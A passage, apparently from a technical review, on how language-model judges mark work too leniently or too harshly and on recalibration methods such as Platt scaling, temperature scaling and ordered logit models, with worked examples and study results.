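| Preference for the number 8 | 1, 3, 8, 8, 8 | 5.6 |

Subtracting one point corrects the constant shift, which is called leniency in latent-score models. The same subtraction would leave the reluctant judge's mark for the worst essay 3 points too high and make its marks for the two best essays too low. No formula can recover the order of the three weakest essays from that judge's marks, because it gave all three the same mark. The compressing judge's average is right for this set of essays, but it would overrate a class of weak writers and underrate a class of strong ones. A judge's preference for a particular number can raise or lower its average, depending on the number.

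### Judges that miss errors

The best-known evidence that language-model judges are generous concerns their reluctance to reject. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and asked for feedback to help the students fix them. All 14 models then judged whether each comment in the feedback was valid. People checked all 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 92.4% valid.

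Most of the 14 judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments (the true positive rate) but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones (the true negative rate). More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by every judge. Jain and colleagues call this *agreeableness bias*.

How much this leniency raises the average mark depends on how much of the work is bad. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of valid comments and rejected exactly 25% of invalid ones would accept 94.4% of these comments, 2 points more than the 92.4% that are valid. It would judge 90.6% of them correctly, fewer than the 92.4% it would get right by accepting everything. If half the comments were invalid, the same judge would accept 85.5% of all comments and overestimate the share that are valid by more than 35 points.

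Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, giving marks that were too low. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest share of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share. At those rates it would accept about 81% of all the comments, 11 percentage points below the share that were valid.

The largest error by any single judge was also an underestimate. People found 92.8% of the comments by one model, Qwen Coder Plus, valid, but one judge put the figure at 75.2%. Although the judges as a group overestimated quality, a single judge chosen at random could still underestimate it substantially.

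### Voting, vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues then tried to estimate each model's share of valid comments by combining the judges:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, original data | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, repaired data | 4.8 points |
| Veto by four judges, repaired data | 2.8 points |
| Regression, with human labels for five models | 1.2 points |

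The majority vote accepted a comment if at least eight of the 14 judges did. But 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because judges had not followed the required format, and a missing verdict had the same effect as a vote to reject. The 14.8-point error must have come from underestimating a model, because even accepting every comment would have overestimated each of the six models by at most 13.5 points. Recovering verdicts in which judges had misquoted the comment or used a non-standard label reduced the missing verdicts to 3.5% and the error to 4.8 points. Most of the original error therefore came from how the vote handled missing verdicts and had little to do with agreeableness.

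Under the veto, a comment fails if at least four judges reject it. This rule accepted 95.5% of the valid comments and rejected 30.9% of the invalid ones. At those rates, it would wrongly reject about 248 of the 5,973 comments and wrongly accept about 313. These errors nearly cancel, so the average is off by only about 1 point even though the veto misses most of the invalid comments. The method is therefore better suited to comparing models than to deciding which comments a student should see.

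Requiring fewer votes for a veto would soon do more harm than good. The 14 judges unanimously accepted only 58% of the valid comments, so letting any one judge veto a comment could reject up to 42% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that requiring four votes worked best. In a held-out test on the unrepaired data, the veto's error was 4.4 points.

The regression uses human labels more directly. It estimates each judge's true positive and true negative rates from models whose feedback people have checked, then finds the share of valid comments that best explains how often the judges accepted a new model's feedback. With no human labels, its error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model it matched the best vote, and with labels for five its error fell to 1.2 points.

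That last figure is an average over six tests, each on one held-out model, while the voting figures are for the worst of the six models, so the table somewhat overstates the regression's advantage. With labels for at least four models, the regression still beat the best vote, whichever models supplied the labels.

The regression assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it marks, which may fail if a new model makes subtler mistakes. Jain and colleagues also studied only one task, and their newest judges date from 2025. Their figures of 96% and 25% should be rechecked before anyone applies them to current judges or other kinds of work.

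### Examples in the prompt

Developers often include a few marked examples in a judge's prompt. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the verdicts in those examples affect the judge's own. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos by comparing them with reference answers. Between tests, they changed only the four examples in the prompt. Two people labelled 200 answers from each of the question sets NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, and another language model settled their disagreements.

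| Examples accepted | Judge accepts, NExT-QA | Judge accepts, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When three of the four examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points higher than the human rate on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. When three were rejections, it was within 1.5 points of the human rate.

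The judge made many mistakes with either set of examples. On NExT-QA, when most of the examples were rejected, it made 33 wrong acceptances and 30 wrong rejections, which almost cancelled out. When most were accepted, it made 66 wrong acceptances and seven wrong rejections. The total rose only from 63 to 73, but nearly all of the mistakes were now wrong acceptances.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards accepting answers, so accepted examples strengthen that bias while rejected ones must first overcome it. Their results give little evidence of such a bias, since with balanced examples the judge accepted fewer answers than people did in three of the four cases. They did not record the token scores needed to test the explanation.

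The asymmetry is also uncertain, because it rests on one small judge and one set of examples in each direction, and the set with three acceptances had a different mix of question types. The experiment is better evidence that four examples can badly inflate a judge's marks than that rejected examples can never lower them.

### Favourite numbers and the range of the scale

Some of the marks a language-model judge gives reflect a preference for certain numbers rather than the quality of the work. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models mark summaries of news articles on a five-point scale and changed only its numbering, from 0–4 to 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. On the 2–6 scale, Llama models mostly gave 4, the middle mark, and smaller Qwen 2.5 models gave 2, the lowest.

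The Qwen models also favoured 2 on the 0–4 scale, where it is the middle mark. They seem to have preferred the number itself, whatever its place on the scale. Renumbering also changed how well judges ranked the summaries. Llama-3.1-8B's rank correlation with human marks was 0.26 on the 2–6 scale and 0.43 on the 3–7 scale.

One can measure such preferences by removing the work altogether. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, asked five open models for random numbers within the marking range. A model without favourites would give every number the same probability. For each number *y*, they calculate

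B(*y*) = log(uniform probability of *y*) − log(model's probability of *y*)

and add a multiple of B(*y*) to the model's raw score for that number when it marks real work.

Suppose a model asked for a random number from 1 to 5 gives 4 a probability of 40% and each other number 15%. A uniform choice would give each number 20%, so at full strength the correction halves the weight of a 4 and multiplies the weight of each other number by 1.33. If the model was evenly divided between 3 and 4 for an essay, the correction lowers the probability of a 4 from 50% to 27% and the average mark from 3.5 to 3.27.

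The correction's effect varied by task and model. When the request for a random number included the marking instructions, the correction lowered the mean squared error for summaries from 2.15 to 1.02, averaged over the five models. For judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, the error fell from 3.01 to 1.57, but nearly all of that drop came from Llama. The other four models averaged 1.48 before correction and 1.40 after. An older method, which estimates the bias from empty inputs such as "N/A", did slightly better on that task. For rating the helpfulness of chatbot replies, the new correction hardly changed the error.

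Post-training may be one source of these habits. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, unlike base models, avoid round numbers when choosing a number. We can't infer from this whether post-training raises marks, since a model could avoid 50 by choosing either 47 or 53.

A finer scale helps less than one might expect. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, found that judges used a 0–100 scale so unevenly that it was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. According to *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numerical scale and found larger differences on tasks where marking requires judgement than on tasks with checkable answers.

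### Earlier scores

A judge may also see a mark from an earlier round, for example when a system revises a text until it passes. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models mark 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier mark. The earlier mark was random and always below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

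Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when they saw this record. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average mark fell by 0.71, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 and 14 percentage points. Neither asking the judge to reason first nor warning it to ignore the record reduced the effect in the case that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested.

Judges gave lower marks when they saw a record of an earlier failing score. This effect has been called *anchoring*, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number seen beforehand. If that were the cause, an earlier score of 0.5 should pull marks down much further than one of 3.5. But in a closer examination of a few cases, mainly with GPT-4.1, the size of the earlier score made little difference compared with the presence of the record. The judge may have treated the text as one that had already failed.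 The experiment used only failing scores, so it doesn't show whether a high earlier score would raise marks.

### Compression towards the middle

Psychologists call the avoidance of extreme ratings *central tendency*. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) looked for it in a screening test for cognitive impairment. In the test, a patient draws a clock face and a clinician rates the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). They used 597 drawings, about 100 for each rating. Of the 97 drawings that people had rated 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a rating of 1. Of the 100 that people had rated 5, it gave 60 a rating of 4.

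At the ends of a scale, some errors towards the middle are unavoidable, because a drawing rated 0 can only be misrated upwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on clinicians' ratings. GPT-5 erred towards the middle in 34.0% of its ratings, moderately more often than the trained model, at 25.6%.

GPT-5 also seems to err differently at the two ends of the scale. It gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings rated 0 and to only two of those rated 1, so it could tell them apart but gave the lowest rating too rarely. At the top, it gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings rated 5 and to 26 of those rated 4, so it probably couldn't distinguish the two groups. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reluctance to give the top rating, but reluctance alone would still leave more 5s among the better drawings.

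Giving GPT-5 thirty rated examples, five for each level, raised the share of 5s it rated correctly from 22% to 52%, but the share of 0s it rated correctly rose only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical language from the prompt made the ratings worse.

University marking shows the same pattern. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. On average, the models' marks were 11.6 points too high for work that people had marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for first-class work (70 or above). When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3.

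Sorting the work by an imperfect human mark exaggerates the errors at both ends, as it did with Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays. But sorting doesn't affect the overall spread of the marks, and the models' marks were less spread out than the human ones. At every university, the standard deviation of each model's marks was between 46% and 83% of the human figure.

Averaging the three models' marks did not remove the compression, because the models often erred in the same direction. All three did so on 63.4% of the assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent. Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks made none of them more accurate. Stretching the marks afterwards restored their spread but also enlarged the models' errors. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks reduced its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points, but also stretching the marks to match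 the human spread raised it to 7.6.

### Judges that are harsher than people

In the study by Corsi and colleagues, all three models were also slightly harsh overall, by 0.8 to 4.2 points depending on the model and university. Other essay judges are much harsher. On the English essays that Sunkavalli tested, all 11 judges gave lower average marks than trained raters, by 12 to 31% of the scale. When the pass mark for the Brazilian essays was set at 600 out of 1,000, 56% of the whole sample passed under human marking but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite.

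Newer judges also tend to rate other kinds of work lower than people do. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria. All three gave lower ratings than people on six of the seven sets with graded scales. The gap was largest for essays by learners of English, where 36.3% of people's ratings were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% of any model's.

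Part of this gap probably comes from how Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the human ratings. The raters' average fell halfway between two levels in 46.8% of cases, and rounding these up raised the human ratings by about 0.23 levels. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, or that the models were reluctant to give top ratings, but they can't distinguish these explanations with their data.

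Even on this test, models were not always harsher than people. Perplexity's Decider, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text, rated work lower than people did on only four of the seven sets. In a much smaller study, *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026), people and a language model scored 30 reports on racial disparities in sentencing. The model's scores were lower than the human scores by 0.01 to 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the criterion.

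### When marks come out high or low

The type of decision the judge has to make probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. To reject a comment on a student's program, a judge has to find a specific mistake, and a comment with an unnoticed mistake passes by default. Marks therefore tend to be too high when a judge has to accept or reject work and much of that work has faults that are hard to see. This can be worse when most of the examples in the prompt are of accepted work.

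On a graded scale, an essay must meet the criteria to earn a high mark, so a judge that misses its strengths gives it a lower one. Strong work is then likely to be marked too low and weak work too high, and the class average depends on how much of each there is. A record of earlier failure lowers marks further, as do criteria written more strictly than human raters apply them.

Despite these tendencies, models can agree well with human raters. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that models marked Estonia's national school-leaving essays about as accurately as human raters. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of research up to August 2025, found that agreement varied substantially across studies.

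The direction can't be predicted from the model's name either. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average mark for the same Brazilian essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. Replacing Nova Lite with Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. Marking the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five version changes Sunkavalli studied, but detecting the smallest, a drop of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

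## How can a single probability be recalibrated?

Recalibration corrects a model's reported probabilities without changing the model. It uses past probabilities and their outcomes to fit a function that maps reported probabilities to corrected ones, then applies that function to new forecasts. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works for commercial models.

### Platt scaling

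The best-known function of this kind is *Platt scaling*, which John Platt published in 1999. According to *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023), its original purpose was to calibrate support vector machines, an older type of classifier. For a reported probability *p*,

corrected *p* = sigmoid(*a* × logit(*p*) + *b*)

where sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns a logit back into a probability. The same formula in terms of odds is

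corrected odds = e^*b* × (original odds)^*a*

The parameter *b* multiplies all the odds by the same factor, so it shifts every prediction in the same direction. The parameter *a* makes predictions more extreme if it is above 1 and less extreme if it is between 0 and 1.

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.4, a forecast of 90% becomes about 67%. Its odds are 9, and multiplying their square root, 3, by e^(−0.4), or 0.67, gives new odds of 2.01. With *a* = 1.73 and *b* = 0, a forecast of 70% becomes about 81%, because its logit rises from 0.847 to 1.466.

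| Original forecast | *a* = 0.5, *b* = −0.4 | *a* = 1.73, *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 2% |
| 30% | 30% | 19% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 70% | 51% | 81% |
| 90% | 67% | 98% |

The settings in the middle column suit a model whose forecasts are too extreme and too high. They lower every forecast above about 31% and raise every forecast below it. The settings in the right column suit a model whose forecasts stay too close to 50%.

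### Fitting the two parameters

Platt scaling is logistic regression with a single predictor, the logit of the model's probability. Let *x* be that logit for each past forecast, *q* the corrected probability, and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. The log-likelihood of the outcomes is

Σ [*y* log *q* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *q*)]

The slope of each term with respect to *ax* + *b* is simply *y* − *q*. At the peak, the slopes with respect to *b* and *a* are both zero, which gives two equations:

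Σ (*y* − *q*) = 0

Σ *x*(*y* − *q*) = 0

The first equation makes the corrected probabilities add up to the number of events that happened, so the signed gap on the fitting data is zero. The second removes any linear relation between the remaining errors and the logits. A computer usually has to search for the solution, but the earlier example of 100 answers is simple enough to solve by hand. In that example, the model had 90% confidence in 50 answers and got 35 of them right, and had 60% confidence in the other 50 and got 25 right.

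| Parameters fitted | *a* | *b* | 90% becomes | 60% becomes | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 90% | 60% | 0.739 |
| *b* only | 1 | −0.81 | 80% | 40% | 0.676 |
| *a* only | 0.37 | 0 | 69% | 54% | 0.653 |
| Both | 0.47 | −0.19 | 70% | 50% | 0.652 |

With both parameters free, the corrected values match the observed frequencies exactly, because two parameters can always fit two points. The fitted *a* is the calibration slope that medical statisticians report.

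The estimate of *a* is still very uncertain with a hundred answers. Its standard error here is 0.23, so a 95% interval runs from almost 0 to 0.93. With four times as many answers, the interval would be half as wide.

### Temperature scaling, binning and isotonic regression

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced *temperature scaling*, which divides all of a model's logits by a single parameter, the temperature *T*, before the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this is Platt scaling with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1/*T*, as in the third row of the table above.

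*Histogram binning* sorts past forecasts into bins and replaces each new forecast with the observed frequency in its bin. *Isotonic regression* does the same, but chooses its bins from the data so that the corrected value never falls as the forecast rises. It merges neighbouring groups in the same way as the method described earlier for drawing reliability diagrams.

| Method | Quantities to estimate | Assumption | Typical failure |
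|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Forecasts are only too extreme or too cautious | Leaves 50% at 50%, even if all forecasts are too high |
| Platt scaling | 2 | The error is a straight line on the logit scale | Misses curved errors |
| Histogram binning | One per bin | The true frequency is the same throughout a bin | Noisy bins and sudden jumps between them |
| Isotonic regression | As many steps as the data support | The true frequency never falls as the forecast rises | Fits chance patterns in small samples |

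The two methods in the lower rows can correct an error of almost any shape, but they need much more data. If a bin holds ten past forecasts and the true frequency is 70%, the observed frequency has a standard error of 14 percentage points. With 100 forecasts the standard error is still nearly 5 points, so ten such bins need about a thousand outcomes. Isotonic regression is especially unreliable at the ends of the range. If the three highest forecasts in the fitting data all came true, it assigns 100% to any later forecast that high, and a single failure then makes the log score infinite.

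When there are several possible labels, researchers often fit these two methods to each label separately. *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (2019) points out that the corrected probabilities may then not add to 1, and that the most probable label can change, though it rarely did in that study. Temperature scaling never changes the most probable label.

With enough data, the choice of recalibration method may make little difference. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, recalibrated existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 yes-or-no questions. The Brier score was 0.07573 with Platt scaling and 0.07556 with isotonic regression.

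### Probabilities written as text

All these methods were designed for the scores that a classifier computes internally. A language model states its probabilities as text, so they must be converted to logits before temperature scaling. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, describe the distortion that results from skipping this step. If a model writes 0% and 100% for two labels, and 0 and 1 are put through a softmax as if they were logits, the results are 27% and 73%. No pair of written probabilities can produce a more extreme result. In their example on film reviews, the stated probabilities were overconfident, but the best temperature after this mistake was 0.31, a value that normally indicates underconfidence.

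Their remedy is the *inverse softmax*. It takes the logarithm of each stated probability as a stand-in for the missing logit. Adding a constant to all the logarithms makes no difference, because the softmax cancels it. Dividing by *T* and applying the softmax then gives

corrected *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of each probability by a number called the temperature, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. A temperature of 2 changes probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% to 59%, 21% and 21%. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is the logit, so Platt scaling on logits already includes temperature scaling. The formula also corrects sets of probabilities that don't add up to 1, which are common in some models. With 60 labels to choose from, Mixtral's probabilities added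 up to 1 only 58% of the time.

Wang and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each model and task. On the film reviews, the best temperature was 1.39 for Mixtral and 0.64 for Claude 3 Sonnet, so Mixtral's probabilities needed flattening and Claude's needed sharpening. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 3.4 to 1.8 points for Mixtral and from 5.2 to 1.0 for Claude. A lower ECE did not always mean better probabilities. When Claude classified emotions, its ECE halved but its log score got worse.

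Stated probabilities of 0 and 100% are a different problem, because their logits are infinite and no values of *a* and *b* can make them less extreme. The usual solution is to replace them first with slightly less extreme values, but the choice of replacement strongly affects the result. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0, a stated 100% becomes 91% if it is first replaced with 99%, 97% if replaced with 99.9%, and 99% if replaced with 99.99%.

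Rounding also limits what a correction can achieve. Wang and colleagues found that models mostly used the eleven values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A correction based only on these values can produce at most eleven different probabilities, and it must give every case marked 0.9 the same corrected value. Binning suits such data because each value, including 0 and 1, can have its own bin. But rarely used values will have too few outcomes for a reliable estimate.

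### The AIA Forecaster

The most prominent use of Platt scaling in language-model forecasting makes forecasts more extreme. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model, by default OpenAI's o3, search the news independently and forecast the same event. Another copy investigates their disagreements, and the system then applies Platt scaling with *a* = √3 (about 1.73) and *b* = 0.

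Alur and colleagues argue that language models hedge, probably because of post-training. In one of their examples, a model was asked whether a swimming record would still stand a month later. It calculated that the record had a more than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Another example is weaker evidence of hedging. The model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise, close to its estimate of the historical base rate, about 61%. The index did rise, but a single rise doesn't show that 60% was too low.

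Their results on ForecastBench, a set of yes-or-no questions drawn from prediction markets and public data, are better evidence. Without a correction, the average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed at √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
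| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

For the middle column, Alur and colleagues corrected each forecast with parameters fitted to the other questions in the same benchmark. When they used parameters fitted to a different benchmark, Platt scaling kept about half of its improvement and isotonic regression only about a seventh. Isotonic regression is more flexible and had apparently fitted more patterns specific to one benchmark. The fixed value did better than Platt parameters from the other benchmark and almost as well as those from the same one.

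The best coefficient for this system in hindsight was 2.27, but Alur and colleagues kept √3 to avoid tailoring it to the benchmark. They calculated that the best coefficient for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, was 1.72. People have had no post-training, so hedging by language models can't be the only reason such a correction helps.

### Why averages need a different correction

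The value √3 comes from a theory about combining experts' forecasts. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) study how to average several experts' forecasts and then *extremize* the average, or move it further from the prior (the probability before anyone has seen evidence).

This can help when forecasters have independent evidence. For example, if two experts start from a prior of 50% and each sees independent evidence that raises the probability to 80%, or odds of 4, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of 94%. The average of their forecasts is only 80%, so the right correction is *a* = 2. If both experts saw the same evidence, 80% is already correct and *a* should be 1.

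Someone who sees only the two forecasts can't tell these situations apart. Neyman and Roughgarden use the same ambiguity to prove a limit on how well any fixed factor can do. Ten runs of one language model probably fall between the two cases, since they share training but may find different articles.

The correction should also depend on the base rate, but Platt scaling with *b* = 0 always moves forecasts away from 50%. If only 10% of similar events happen, a forecast of 30% reflects evidence in favour of the event, so the theory would raise it, but the √3 correction lowers it to 19%.

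### The same coefficient on other forecasts

In November 2026, Yuan, Alur and colleagues, in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the √3 correction to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on newer ForecastBench questions. The Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Alur had also worked on the AIA Forecaster, so unfamiliarity with the implementation is unlikely to explain the worse score.

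| Treatment of GPT-5.1's forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1517 |
| Platt scaling with *a* = √3 | 0.1542 |
| Moving forecasts towards the average for related questions | 0.1503 |
| Multiplying all forecasts by a constant below 1 | 0.1498 |
| Averaging ten runs | 0.1417 |

The results probably differ mainly because these were single forecasts, while the AIA Forecaster's were averages of ten. A single run contains random error that makes some forecasts too extreme, and multiplying the forecast's logit enlarges that error. Averaging removes much of the error and leaves forecasts that may be too cautious. Yuan and colleagues did not apply √3 to their ten-run average, which would have tested this explanation. Their prompt also told the model that the scoring penalised overconfidence, and the model may have hedged less or more than o3 did. They did not report whether chance could explain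 the worsening.

How often the events happen determines whether the correction helps. It changes a forecast of 70% to 81%, and the expected Brier score improves only if the true frequency is closer to 81% than to 70%:

| Share of 70% forecasts that come true | Change in expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 80% | −0.010 |
| 70% | +0.013 |
| 60% | +0.035 |

The break-even point is about 76%. GPT-4.1's high forecasts in Lu's study came true much less often than stated, so this correction would have made them worse. It also would not have changed the forecasts of the Claude models that gave around 50% to events that happened 80% of the time, because the logit of 50% is zero and stays zero when multiplied, so correcting those forecasts required a positive *b*.

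### Corrections that depend on the question

A single pair of parameters can't correct a model that is too confident on one kind of question and too cautious on another. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, therefore adds an offset *d* for each source of questions:

corrected *p* = sigmoid(*a* × logit(*p*) + *b* + *d*)

The model in that study tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics. Offsets fitted separately would be unreliable for sources with few questions, so Murphy fits all the parameters together and adds the sum of the squared offsets to the log loss as a penalty.

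The penalty has the most effect on sources with the least evidence. Suppose the shared parameters give 50% for every question from one source, but 80% of its events happen. Without a penalty, the offset would raise the forecasts to 80%. With Murphy's penalty added to the total log loss, the offset would raise them only to 66% after ten events and to 78% after a hundred.

In preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, adding offsets to Platt scaling improved accuracy slightly. Murphy measures accuracy with the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better. When the model didn't see market prices, ordinary Platt scaling added 1.48 points and the version with offsets added 1.80. When it did see them, the gains were 0.72 and 0.98. (Near a Brier score of 0.10, one point corresponds to a change of about 0.006 in the Brier score.) For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no overall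 gain distinguishable from chance.

Even the Gemini result may be optimistic. Murphy tested each forecast with parameters fitted to all the others, but the others could include the same question with a different deadline. If a price is above some level after 30 days, it is more likely to be above it after 90, so the fitting data contained information about the outcomes being tested.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* goes further and lets the correction depend on the question's wording. Its *Beta-Bernoulli calibrator* is a language model with 1 billion parameters that reads the question and another model's forecast. Instead of one probability it produces a Beta distribution, a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), is the corrected forecast, and the spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is. (The full version mixes five such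 curves.)

The calibrator can't learn the spread of its distribution from outcomes alone. Beta distributions with parameters (30, 20) and (3, 2) both have a mean of 60%, so they give any single outcome the same likelihood, even though their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator to match the distribution of human forecasts for each question, or of market prices over time.

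They compared it with simpler corrections on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, the platforms that supplied the training data, and on 3,208 questions from another market, Kalshi. These are the results for forecasts by Qwen3-32B:

| Correction | Brier score, familiar platforms | AUC, familiar platforms | ECE, familiar platforms | Brier score, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
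| None | 0.158 | 0.661 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.661 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.137 | 0.662 | 0.040 | 0.244 | 0.141 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.686 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Platt scaling, because the researchers applied its formula to the raw probability instead of the logit. In that form, no choice of parameters leaves all forecasts unchanged, so the method has to distort forecasts that are already calibrated. This may explain why it raised the ECE of an initially well-calibrated forecasting model from 0.046 to 0.061.

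Much of the calibrator's advantage may also come from learning what usually happens. A version that read only the question, not the forecast, had a Brier score of 0.140, slightly better than the 0.146 for Claude Sonnet 4's uncorrected forecasts. Those forecasts were still better at ranking events by likelihood, with an AUC of 0.723 against 0.650.

### Ranking and new populations

An increasing function can't change which of two forecasts is higher, so Platt scaling with a positive *a* leaves the AUC unchanged, as the table shows. Isotonic regression can change it only by creating ties. In the example of 100 answers, even perfect recalibration therefore lowers the Brier score only from 0.255 to 0.230. Offsets for each source and the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator can improve the ranking because they also use information about the question.

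Adding new information can improve forecasts much more than fitting a better recalibration curve. Tiwari and colleagues improved the Brier score by 0.00017 when they replaced Platt scaling with isotonic regression, and by 0.00254 when they added forecasts from four language models, even though the best of those models was 25% worse by itself than the forecasts it helped to correct.

The other main danger is that a correction fitted on one population can make forecasts worse on another, as the Kalshi results show. Both simple methods improved Qwen3-32B's forecasts on the familiar platforms but worsened them on Kalshi, where the Platt-scaled forecasts scored no better than a constant 50% would have. A difference in base rates could cause such a failure. Suppose that 20% of events happen in the fitting data and 40% in the new population, and that the model distinguishes events that happen from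 those that don't equally well in both. The prior odds rise from 0.25 to 0.67, so every corrected forecast should have odds 2.67 times as high. A corrected forecast of 30% should then be 53%. Changing *b* by 0.98 would fix this, but discovering that the change is needed requires outcomes from the new population.

Tiwari and colleagues refit their correction as outcomes arrive, using only those already known when each forecast was made. They apply no recalibration until 150 past forecasts have known outcomes.

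## How do latent-score models connect a judge's ratings to human ratings?

Platt scaling corrects the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Latent-score models extend the idea to ratings with several levels, such as 1 to 5, which many judges give. They assume that each piece of work has an unobserved quality score on a continuous scale, and that each rater, human or machine, has its own way of converting that score into a rating. Estimating how a judge's conversion differs from people's makes it possible to use the judge's ratings to predict the ones people would have given.

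### The ordered logit model

The *ordered logit* model divides the latent scale into ratings by means of cutoffs. A five-point scale has four cutoffs, one between each pair of neighbouring ratings. If an answer has the latent score *Z*, and αₖ is the cutoff between rating *k* and the next one up, then

P(rating is *k* or lower) = sigmoid(αₖ − *Z*)

The probability of a particular rating is the difference between two of these values. An answer whose score is exactly at a cutoff is equally likely to be rated above or below it.

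Suppose that people's cutoffs are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, while a judge's are all lower by 1, at −3, −2, −0.5 and 1. The judge is lenient, because an answer needs a lower score to reach each rating. An answer with a latent score of −0.5 would get these ratings:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18% | 20% | 35% | 19% | 8% | 2.78 |
| Judge | 8% | 11% | 32% | 32% | 18% | 3.42 |

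On the logit scale this leniency is the same for every answer. In marks it isn't, because ratings can't go below 1 or above 5:

| Latent score | People's average | Judge's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.18 | 1.42 | +0.24 |
| −0.5 | 2.78 | 3.42 | +0.64 |
| 3 | 4.63 | 4.84 | +0.21 |

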